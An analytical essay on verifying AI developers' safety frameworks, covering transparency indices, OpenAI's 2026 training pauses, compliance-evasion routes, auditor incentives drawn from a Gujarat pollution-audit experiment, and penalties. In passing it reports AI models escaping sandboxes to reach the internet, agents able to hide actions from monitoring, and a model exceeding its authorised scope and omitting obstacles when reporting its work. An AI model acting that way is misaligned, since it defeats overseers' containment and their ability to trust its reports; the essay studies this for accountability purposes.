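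The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures disclosure almost entirely. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a developer reveals the size of its training data or how often it enforces its usage rules. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. A few indicators require an action, such as evaluating the model's risks before release, but the company has to publish the result to earn the point.

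The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but part of the fall may come from the new indicators and from the companies that the researchers scored for the first time. The researchers also had to collect the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic, that did not submit reports, whereas every company scored in 2024 had submitted one. The clearest evidence of changed conduct is a company's decision to stop or start disclosing a particular fact. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, and a change of scoring rules can't explain that.

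Between 2023 and 2024, the index's average score rose from 37 to 58 on the same 100 indicators, after the researchers began asking companies for reports. Companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, so the index probably did change what they disclosed. But several earned points by stating that they did not use human labour to create training data, which gave the public new information without any change in how those companies worked.

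The Future of Life Institute attempts the broadest assessment. Its summer 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June. Staff collected public material and sent the companies a survey, and seven outside experts then graded each area. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

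Ten of the 37 indicators are about information sharing, so this index gives disclosure less weight than the transparency index does. It also covers test results, governance and the companies' political positions. But much of the evidence still comes from the companies. On the Future of Life Institute's scorecard, eight of the nine companies have a better grade for information sharing than overall, and Meta has the same grade for both. Either companies find disclosure easier than the other things they are graded on, or the experts graded it more leniently.

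The experts chose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't measure how far they agreed. This makes small changes hard to interpret, such as OpenAI's fall from a C+ to a C between the winter and summer editions. The grades alone don't show whether the company or the experts' judgement had changed. The written findings are more useful. The institute advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before broad deployment inside the company instead of afterwards, and an auditor could check dated records to see whether OpenAI did so.

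### What caused the pauses of 2026

OpenAI held back a model or halted training at least four times between July and September 2026. Each decision probably delayed the company's work or lost it money, which makes these decisions better evidence of conduct than a grade. However, a pause can be credited to a safety standard only if the standard helped cause it.

A pause should leave different records depending on its cause. If a framework caused the pause, the records should show a test result at or near a threshold, an order that cites it, and a restart once the framework's conditions were met. A pause caused by an incident should begin soon after staff discover the incident and end when they have repaired the weakness. Outside pressure should leave a dated request whose terms match what the company then did. The company may also have paused for commercial reasons, for example because customers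 would have disliked the product.

Outside pressure is the easiest of these to establish. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the US government asked for time to assess its capabilities. The public launch followed on 9 July. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because of concerns about hacking. These restrictions are evidence of the government's influence, but we can't tell from them what either company's framework would have achieved alone.

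In July OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused an unreleased model that had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The incident is the obvious cause of that pause. The August pause on Astra is harder to explain because it had two possible causes. Astra was approaching the Critical level for cyberattacks, at which the Preparedness Framework calls for a halt, and the Hugging Face breach had just become public. OpenAI cited both when it announced new safeguards.

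The framework probably explains why OpenAI singled out Astra, but it explains the restart less well. OpenAI resumed its largest training run on 28 August and designated Astra as Critical four days later. It had planned to update the framework before any model reached that level but had not done so, and Not For Private Gain argues that the company was improvising the safeguards. OpenAI could reply that it had specified them in its announcements. An auditor could learn more from the date of the test result that first suggested possible Critical capability. If managers had ordered the pause as soon as they saw that result, before they knew about the breach, the framework would be the main reason for the pause.

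Comparing OpenAI's September pause with its response to a July incident is more revealing. On 4 July, agents in OpenAI's hacking evaluations crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed the evaluations on 7 July, days before the attack on Hugging Face. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This time OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to a company statement cited in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

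OpenAI also did more before restarting training. Its 23 October post, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, describes offline environments for training and evaluation, which the company's strongest models then tried to break out of. The models found unknown software flaws and misconfigured services that let them escape and reach the internet, and OpenAI made repairs before training resumed on 1 October. The company responded far more strongly to a containment breach in September than it had in July, which is the best public evidence that its conduct changed.

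The comparison has weaknesses. OpenAI understood less in early July about what its agents were doing, so its staff may have thought they were repairing an ordinary crash. The evidence for the repairs also comes mainly from the company. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

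The framework's wording can't explain much of the difference between July and September, because OpenAI had apparently not revised it in between, although by September the company had placed Astra at the Critical level. OpenAI may have learned from the breach, or it may have responded to scrutiny from the press and 15 state attorneys general. Its review of its agents' past activity led it to notify more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity. To separate the two explanations, an auditor could examine how the company responded to each incident when staff first noticed it, and compare the incidents that became public with similar ones that did not. If OpenAI stopped work only after the public ones, outside pressure was probably decisive.

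The fourth decision was to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope and telling users what work it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra followed nearly two months later. OpenAI's stated reason is about safety, but it is also a good commercial reason, since few businesses want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. The company did not say that the model had crossed a threshold in its framework.

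The replacement makes it harder to judge how firm the standard was. According to the system card passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than the original GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It may still have been much better than GPT-6.1. OpenAI could show this by publishing all three models' results on the same test, the score it required for release, and the date it set that score. If GPT-6.2 did no better than the model it had shelved, OpenAI must have chosen between them on some basis other than how honestly they reported their work.

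OpenAI's board has also delayed launches, but outsiders can't yet interpret those delays. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit that controls the company, testified in the trial of *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for information had held up other models. Sworn testimony is riskier to falsify than a press release, but the public doesn't know which models he meant or what prompted the requests. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to disclose when and how the committee used this power. With those dates, an outsider could compare each request with the test results and incidents that the committee knew about at the time.

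## How a developer can claim compliance without changing its conduct

A developer that never delays a launch or strengthens a safeguard because of its safety framework can still claim to comply with it. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied the same problem in employment law. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without defining it closely, and she found that employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. These signalled that a company took the law seriously, whether or not it hired or promoted anyone differently. Edelman called such structures symbolic, though she accepted that some of them also worked. Judges increasingly treated them as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they were effective, and employers thereby helped decide what the law meant.

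AI developers have even more influence, because they write the frameworks themselves. The main public collection of alleged evasions comes from the Midas Project, where Gallagher sorts them into evading, ignoring and changing the rules. The Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules, and the companies' own documents support some of its charges better than others. The only clear breach in the collection is xAI's release of a coding model that did not meet the company's own honesty limit. The other cases involve a disputed reading of the rules or a change the company was entitled to make.

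### Choosing the favourable reading afterwards

A developer can claim that it met its framework's requirements by deciding what they mean only after it knows the facts. This is possible when the requirements can be read in more than one way and the developer decides which reading applies. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application" and also approves decisions to develop or deploy models. The officer could therefore interpret a requirement and use that interpretation to approve a launch on the same day.

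The best-known alleged case is OpenAI's narrow reading of its misalignment clause for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that it had only explained what the clause always meant, and the dispute remains open. An auditor could test that reply by looking for the narrow reading in documents OpenAI wrote before it had the model's test results, such as drafts of the framework or the file on an earlier model. Finding it there would support OpenAI's claim. If the reading first appeared after the results, OpenAI probably changed the rule to fit them.

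### Relying on an earlier model's tests

A developer can also claim that a new product needs no new tests because it is only a version of one already tested. New York City's law on hiring tools had a similar problem, because employers decided for themselves whether the law covered their tools.

On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini models use more computation to reason before answering. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, Google's Frontier Safety Framework required evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Google published no risk results with the update.

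When the Midas Project asked about this, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the tests of that model applied. Google later said that it had also run further safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. According to thezvi in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google then corrected its first statement, saying that the update had not triggered the framework's requirements but that the company had done extra testing anyway and would soon share the results.

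Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the Deep Think update, and thezvi reports that the updated Deep Think was a way of running this newer model. Swagath (2026), in *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms*, also describes the Deep Think upgrade as the new model's technical foundation. Google's first answer may have been loosely true, since the company describes Gemini 3.1 Pro as "based on Gemini 3 Pro". But it was misleading on the main question, whether the old tests still applied.

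Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, defended Google while people still believed that Deep Think used the older model. He argued that a model's abilities depend on how much computation it can use, and that anyone could already build a system that let Gemini 3 Pro think for longer. He said developers should therefore measure what a model can do with, for example, $1,000 of computation. Releasing a mode like Deep Think would then add little risk that they had not already assessed.

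This is a good argument about a mode that only gives the same model more time, provided that the earlier tests allowed for that much computation. It doesn't fit what Google released, because most of the improvement came with a new model. On ARC-AGI-2, Deep Think scored 53.5 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% without Deep Think, which was already 46 points higher.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes a full evaluation under the framework, "focusing on Deep Think mode". The model stayed below all of Google's critical capability levels, which supports the claim that it was safe to launch by the company's own standard. But the evaluation also showed two changes that Google could not have learned about from its tests of the previous model, Gemini 3 Pro. On a test of machine-learning research, the average score rose from 1.04 to 1.27 on a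 scale normalised to human performance. The new model also succeeded almost every time on three tests of situational awareness that no earlier model had solved consistently.

The card doesn't give the dates of the tests. Google may have finished them before 12 February and published the results late, or finished them after customers had begun using the model. Settling this would require records of the exact version customers used on 12 February, the version Google tested, and the date each test ended.

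Whether the framework required the tests is a separate dispute, and the Midas Project has the better reading. Google could argue that a large gain on reasoning puzzles isn't a "material increase in performance" in any dangerous field. But the clause, as Gallagher quotes it, has no such limit, and a company can't know whether a general gain extends to dangerous fields until it has run some tests. Google's practice doesn't settle the matter, because the company published a separate safety document for an earlier version of Deep Think, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), but its dated list, Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, appears to include none for any version of Gemini 3 Deep Think.

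The missing week could also matter under SB 53, if the update was substantial enough to need its own transparency report.

Google has since changed the procedure. Version 3.1 of its framework, published on 17 April, introduced "material capability change assessments" to decide whether a new model version has meaningful new abilities, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026). If Google dates and keeps an assessment for every release, an auditor can examine the assessment even when the company decides against new tests.

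### Writing a separate document for the law

SB 53 doesn't require a developer to include its strictest promises in the framework it publishes under the law. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner" and writes that it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Gallagher thinks Anthropic would probably pass an audit against this framework because the company designed it to be easy to comply with.

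When Anthropic published the compliance framework, it explained that its separate voluntary policy would describe what the company believed best practice should be, even where that went beyond the law or differed from it. In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic added that it wanted to keep the document focused on its most important measures and would deal with other legal duties elsewhere. A company might also have a good reason to keep its most ambitious promises out of a legal document, since it would probably write a more cautious voluntary policy if a state could sue over every sentence.

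The compliance framework also covers some dangers that the voluntary policy now omits. Anthropic says the framework covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear threats, while GovAI notes that version 3.0 of the voluntary policy dropped radiological and nuclear risks and its references to cyber operations. The framework may still require less of the company on each of these dangers. A reviewer could settle the charge that it is thinner by listing every promise in the voluntary policy and marking whether the framework has the same promise, a weaker one or none.

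Keeping a compliance framework separate from a voluntary safety policy appears lawful. Anthropic and OpenAI both do so, while Google does not appear to. The main harm is to the public, who may read the more ambitious voluntary policy and assume that the state can enforce it. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it cited its Responsible Scaling Policy among the practices the bill would formalise. It later wrote that the law ensured companies could not abandon such commitments "quietly". But SB 53 requires a company to publish and justify material changes to the framework it adopts under the law, which apparently doesn't include Anthropic's voluntary policy. When Anthropic rewrote that policy two months later, it explained the changes at length, but apparently by choice.

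### Amending a commitment before it applies

A developer can truthfully claim to follow its current framework if it removes a demanding clause before the clause takes effect. Anthropic's changelog records a small example. The company had defined a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), partly for models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The ASL-3 security standard had explicitly excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who tries to steal the model's weights. The company activated the ASL-3 protections the same month.

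Anthropic's published reason was that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of people getting past the safeguards, which a jailbreak could cause more easily than a theft. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite of the policy, gives a further reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Some staff had believed that the standard required protection even against skilled employees with authorised access, and he thought this was unrealistic in the time available. An auditor would want to know whether Anthropic made the change because of its view of the danger or because of what it could manage.

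The February 2026 rewrite went much further. According to *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company kept its commitment in October 2024 "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Version 3.0 removed it. Anthropic now promises to delay a model only in two situations, both involving models capable of compressing two years of AI progress into one. It will delay if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong protections and Anthropic's are worse. Neither promise applies if a competitor without strong protections is close behind. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation exists.

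Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. Second, governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, one company could not achieve some of the strictest safeguards by itself. Anthropic wrote that it could have defined the higher safety levels so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit.

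Karnofsky also says that under the old policy he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well cross the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to have the required safeguards ready without something like a pause, potentially for years. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements. An auditor could check this by giving the same test results to outside experts, without telling them how a finding would affect the company, and comparing their conclusions with Anthropic's.

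Critics saw the change as a broken promise. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. The commenter argued that a company hasn't committed to a pause if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Gallagher cites a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

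Karnofsky replied that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change dramatically, and that the original proposals had included escape clauses. Anthropic's policy had one too. According to GovAI, the first version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", while the second allowed this if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. But Anthropic didn't use the clause and instead removed its old promise before the condition for suspending it had been met. In version 3.0 it wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful developers continued, "has not yet arisen".

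Version 3.0 also removed a lower threshold for automating AI research, which a model would reach if it could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Earlier that month, the company had used its staff survey to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of that threshold. If a model had reached it, Anthropic would have had to develop an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

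None of this was a breach, because the policy was voluntary and Anthropic announced the changes. A compliance review against the current text could still make the policy look more stable than it was. Anthropic published four more versions by 8 July, so it had five policies within five months. A reviewer should judge each decision by the version in force when it was made, then repeat the check with the version that applied when the model's training began. If a decision passes only under the newer text, the reviewer should tell readers that the amendment made the difference.

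### When revising a framework is sound

Knowledge about AI changes quickly, and a company can't write good rules for models that don't exist yet, so it sometimes has to amend them. The same amendment can correct a bad rule and spare the company from breaking it again. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic extended a limit on the time between full assessments from three months to six. It had found that the shorter limit led staff to run frequent tests rather than thorough ones. This is a sensible reason, but Anthropic had also once missed the three-month limit by three days.

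GovAI's researchers disliked version 3.0 at first but became more positive. They thought Anthropic had three choices: keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They expected a pause to leave Anthropic behind its competitors. The escape clause would have given the company an incentive to argue that its own models added little risk, even if they added a lot. Dropping the promise openly seemed to them the best choice. They also pointed out that Anthropic kept all its existing protections and now publishes regular Risk Reports, which cover some models in internal use.

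Karnofsky argues that removing a burdensome consequence may also make a company more honest about its models. But an honest report of high risk does less good if the company doesn't have to act on it. GovAI's researchers thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, though they had already doubted that the company would ever pause.

A revision is easier to defend if the company makes it before it has the relevant test results and cites new evidence about the danger. It should also replace the old duty with one that outsiders can check. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does fairly well on timing, since Anthropic doesn't appear to have crossed the higher thresholds that would have required a pause. Outsiders can also easily check whether the Risk Reports come out every three to six months, as required. The reasons for the revision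 are weaker. It was a reasonable response to competition, and Anthropic had learned that its thresholds were hard to measure, but it had not learned that the dangers were smaller. It still recommends the stricter safeguards for the industry as a whole.

### Meeting a number without the property behind it

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down once policymakers rely on them for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. People who need a better number look for the easiest way to get one, which may have little to do with the property the number was supposed to measure.

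The fall in xAI's reported dishonesty rate on MASK may partly reflect the new grading. But a developer can also reach a target without changing the test or training on its questions. Suppose it must show a dishonesty rate below 50% and has 20 candidate versions of a model, each of which would lie in 52% of such situations. On a test of 1,000 questions, each version has about a 10% chance of scoring below 50% by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of them passes is:

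1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

Versions of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real chance would be lower. But if one version did score well by luck, the developer could release it and truthfully report its score, even though it would be no more honest than the others. An auditor could expose this by asking how many versions the developer tested and by giving the chosen one new questions, on which its score would tend to return to 52%.

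Goodhart's law applies to a company's conduct as well. Karnofsky warns of "goodharting" when staff find a safety requirement unreasonable and try to satisfy its letter instead of its purpose. To meet its ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic put much of its effort into a few measures, particularly limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which make a model's very large weights harder to copy. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected many smaller improvements that would have made it more secure in general. A reviewer who checked only the protections for the weights would miss any such neglect. A broad attempt to break into the company's systems, by testers free to choose their own method, would be more likely to reveal it.

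### Offering paperwork as proof of practice

The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in the 1990s that audits had become rituals of verification. Auditors increasingly examined an organisation's internal controls rather than its work. Organisations learned to produce the records that auditors wanted, which reassured people whether or not the work had improved.

Descriptions of governance in safety frameworks are open to this criticism. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that Google's new governance section refers to assigned responsibilities and escalation procedures but doesn't identify who makes which decisions or who can block a release. Google may well have good procedures, but an auditor who accepted the section as proof of them would be relying on the company's word.

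Sometimes a company says it has tested a model before it publishes any documentation of the tests. In April 2025, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Gemini 2.5 Pro had gone through testing before its release and that a model card was "forthcoming". A week later, Google had still not published the card. OpenAI had published the system card for Deep Research weeks after releasing the product. The companies may have done all the tests they claimed, but customers were using the models while outsiders had no results to examine.

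Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review about once a year, but the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that the company published a Risk Report on time and sent it to the right people without judging whether the report's reasoning was sound. Karnofsky acknowledges that nothing in the policy forces the company to make its Risk Reports good. He answers that outsiders can compare different companies' reports, which would put pressure on the companies with weaker ones. This could work if other companies publish similar reports, though readers can compare only what each company chooses to disclose.

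Procedural reviews can still be useful despite Power's criticism. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, and note that staff may tell a reviewer about problems they have not reported to senior management. A review is more likely to have these effects if the reviewer follows a real decision from beginning to end. For example, the reviewer could pick one safeguard described in a Risk Report, check the logs to see whether it was running, and ask the responsible staff what they did when it last failed.

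The table lists the signs that an outsider could notice in each case and the remedy that would make the evasion harder.

| Route | Example and its status | Visible sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a favourable reading afterwards | GPT-5.3-Codex: disputed | An explanation of the rule first appears with the results | Publish dated interpretations before testing |
| Relying on an earlier model's tests | Deep Think: disputed | Large gains in ability without new risk results | Record a dated assessment and exact model version for every release |
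| Writing a separate document for the law | Anthropic's compliance framework: apparently lawful | Two safety policies with different promises | Publish a comparison that marks which promises are legally binding |
| Amending a commitment before it applies | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0: lawful change to a voluntary policy | A clause disappears as models approach its threshold | Check decisions against both the old and new versions |
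| Meeting a number without the property | xAI's later MASK scores: real improvement unclear | The score improves when the test or grading changes | Retest old and new models on unseen questions with the same grading |
| Offering paperwork as proof of practice | Google's governance section: practice unknown | Procedures without named decision-makers or records of use | Follow selected decisions through logs and interviews |

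## How auditors' pay, independence and legal penalties affect what is reported

Logs, retests and dated interpretations expose an evasion only if the auditor is willing to report it. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason not to, because the developer can hire another firm next year and other developers may avoid an auditor with a reputation for severity. These pressures can affect even honest auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

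An underspecified criterion lets an auditor favour the client without writing anything false. If a company promises to send a report within ten days and its records show that it took twelve, an auditor can pass it only by misstating a date, and anyone who later sees the records can prove it. If the criterion uses a word like "extensive", the auditor can pass the company by choosing a lenient reading, and readers of the audit can't tell whether the auditor chose it because it fitted the text or because it suited the client.

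### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested what happens when auditors stop depending on the companies they audit. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting industrial plants to commission a yearly environmental audit. An audit firm visits the plant in three seasons, measures pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state's Pollution Control Board. Originally, the plant chose and paid the firm.

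Under that system's safeguards, auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Technical staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half received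 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (fine solid and liquid particles in the air), but in the repeat measurements 59% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, in a range that contained only 19% of the repeats. Across all pollutants, audits showed compliance about 29 percentage points more often than the repeats did. The new rules cut this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so better auditors don't explain the improvement.

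To measure the plants' conduct separately, the researchers had pollution sampled in both groups about six months after the last audits. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, on average, at plants under the new rules. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group contributed to this result, and the estimated reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

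Plants under the new rules polluted less, but their audit reports showed compliance 15 percentage points less often because auditors had stopped hiding breaches. A fall in reported compliance after an audit reform can therefore be a good sign. Likewise, a rising pass rate at AI companies would not by itself show that they had become more careful.

The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, probably because an honest audit report was likely to lead to a severe penalty for them. The Pollution Control Board seldom ordered a plant to close or cut off its electricity when pollution was slightly above the limit, but it did so or threatened to in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit.

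The researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped, but the researchers did not randomise that change. They doubt that higher pay alone would have done much, since an auditor whom nobody checks can take the money without reporting more accurately. According to a summary of the work by Duflo and colleagues, Gujarat officially adopted the reforms in January 2015.

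### From pollution readings to safety judgements

Gujarat limited particulate matter to 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a second inspector could measure the same chimney with the same equipment. Some AI audit work can be repeated in a similar way. A second auditor can check whether a review took place before a release, or rerun a test of how many forbidden requests get past a filter. These repeat checks should work well, provided the second auditor receives the same logs and the same version of the model.

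Incentives for accurate reporting work much less well when a commitment is vague, such as one to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, because two auditors can disagree without either having misreported anything. Paying auditors for accuracy could even do harm, because it would reward them for guessing what a second auditor would think.

Repeat checks could still reveal a bias across many verdicts. Suppose an auditor hired by a developer and one paid from a central fund separately judge the same 40 commitments, all of them open to interpretation. They disagree on eight, and the developer's auditor is more lenient every time. If neither auditor were generally more lenient, all eight disagreements would favour the developer only about once in 256 such comparisons (0.5^8). Each verdict might be defensible on its own, but together the eight would be good evidence of favouritism. This calculation assumes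 that the disagreements are independent. If all eight depended on how the auditors read the word "extensive", they would be little more evidence than a single disagreement.

Randomly assigning auditors would also be harder for AI. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the experiment's first year, whereas few organisations can competently test a frontier model, and some of those already work for the developers. Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing a large accounting firm with an organisation that evaluates models, which would widen the choice somewhat. Duflo and colleagues say that assignments longer than a year may suit complex clients, because an auditor needs time to learn how the client works. They also note that firms in a concentrated market have more reputation to protect, but think American experience shows that concern for reputation isn't enough without oversight.

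The inspectors in Gujarat could also sample wastewater themselves, whereas an AI auditor usually has to ask the developer for its logs.

### Who appoints and pays AI auditors

Illinois will be the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028. The audit terms in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* are closer to Gujarat's old system than to its reformed one.

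| | Gujarat's old system | Gujarat experiment | Illinois from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | The researchers, at random | The developer |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central fund | The developer, but pay can't depend on the result |
| What does the auditor judge? | Pollution against numerical limits | The same | Whether the developer "substantially complied" with its framework and related duties |
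| Who repeats the work? | Nobody routinely | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | The Act provides for no repeat checks |
| Who sees the report? | The plant and the regulator | The same | The developer in full; the state and public with redactions |
| What can follow a breach? | A fine, closure or loss of electricity | The same | A civil penalty of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

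The ban on paying auditors according to their findings removes the most direct incentive to be lenient, but auditors can still hope that leniency will win them next year's contract. The Act doesn't require developers to change auditors. It penalizes developers, but not auditors who write misleading reports.

The test of compliance also leaves auditors room for interpretation, because many framework commitments are vague and the Act doesn't define "substantially". An auditor could read a commitment loosely, find that the developer breached it anyway, and still conclude that the developer had substantially complied. However, the Act requires the report to describe material deviations, explain the reasons for them and set out the auditor's methods. Unless those passages are redacted, outsiders could see which interpretations the auditor chose.

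The audit covers the Act's section on frameworks and transparency, but the duty to report critical incidents is in a different section. An auditor would therefore examine incident reporting only against the commitments in the developer's framework. The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General receive a redacted copy of the audit report and can ask for access to the report, again with redactions. Legislators apparently expected the state to obtain some unredacted copies, because the Act exempts any that these offices hold from public-records requests, but the Act gives them no clear right to demand one.

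Illinois forbids a developer to retain an auditor if either has a "financial interest" in the other, another term the Act leaves undefined. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free, as well as a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. The credits alone were worth about as much as Brundage and colleagues' estimate of the cost of an entire audit at their lowest assurance level, yet it is unclear whether the Illinois Act would count such a gift as a financial interest. Neither the credits nor the choice of model is evidence that METR softened its findings.

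Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose all financial relationships with the companies they audit. They also propose standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop for favourable auditors, and a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry jobs. They call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on their clients. The Illinois Act covers disclosure fairly well, since each report has to list conflicts of interest and explain how the auditor managed them. It doesn't change how auditors are chosen or who pays them.

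California has concentrated on who is qualified to audit. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which covers organisations that assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. CIO Dive reports that the registry will have standards for independence, transparency and integrity. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to certify the first organisations. Review is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can decline it. Certification should keep out incompetent auditors, but Gujarat had certified its auditors too, and a company can still look for the most lenient certified auditor.

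The White House Accord of September 2026 and the pledges Anthropic and OpenAI made that month to have embedded evaluators are also voluntary, and a company that breaks such a pledge faces no statutory fine. Evaluators who work inside a company would see much more than someone who visits once a year. They would also be closer to its staff and interests, which makes it more important that the company can't remove them or hold back their findings.

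### What a breach costs

SB 53 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. It applies when a large developer fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or doesn't follow its own framework. The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines. If a provider of general-purpose models breaks the rules intentionally or negligently, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

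A simple calculation shows when a fine might deter a company that considers only money:

expected penalty = chance of a finding × fine

Suppose a developer can make an extra $70 million in profit by skipping a safety review that its framework requires and launching a model a week early. The fine for one violation of SB 53 is at most $1 million, so it wouldn't deter this developer even if the state were certain to detect the violation. The Illinois maximum of $3 million for a repeated violation wouldn't either. A court could count several violations, but the Illinois Act doesn't specify whether a month of unreviewed use is one violation or thirty.

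If the same developer has an annual turnover of $20 billion, the maximum European fine is $600 million. The company then loses on average if the chance of a finding is above about 12% (70 / 600). That chance has two parts, because someone has to discover what the company did and then decide that it broke the rule:

chance of a finding = chance of discovery × chance that the enforcer finds a breach

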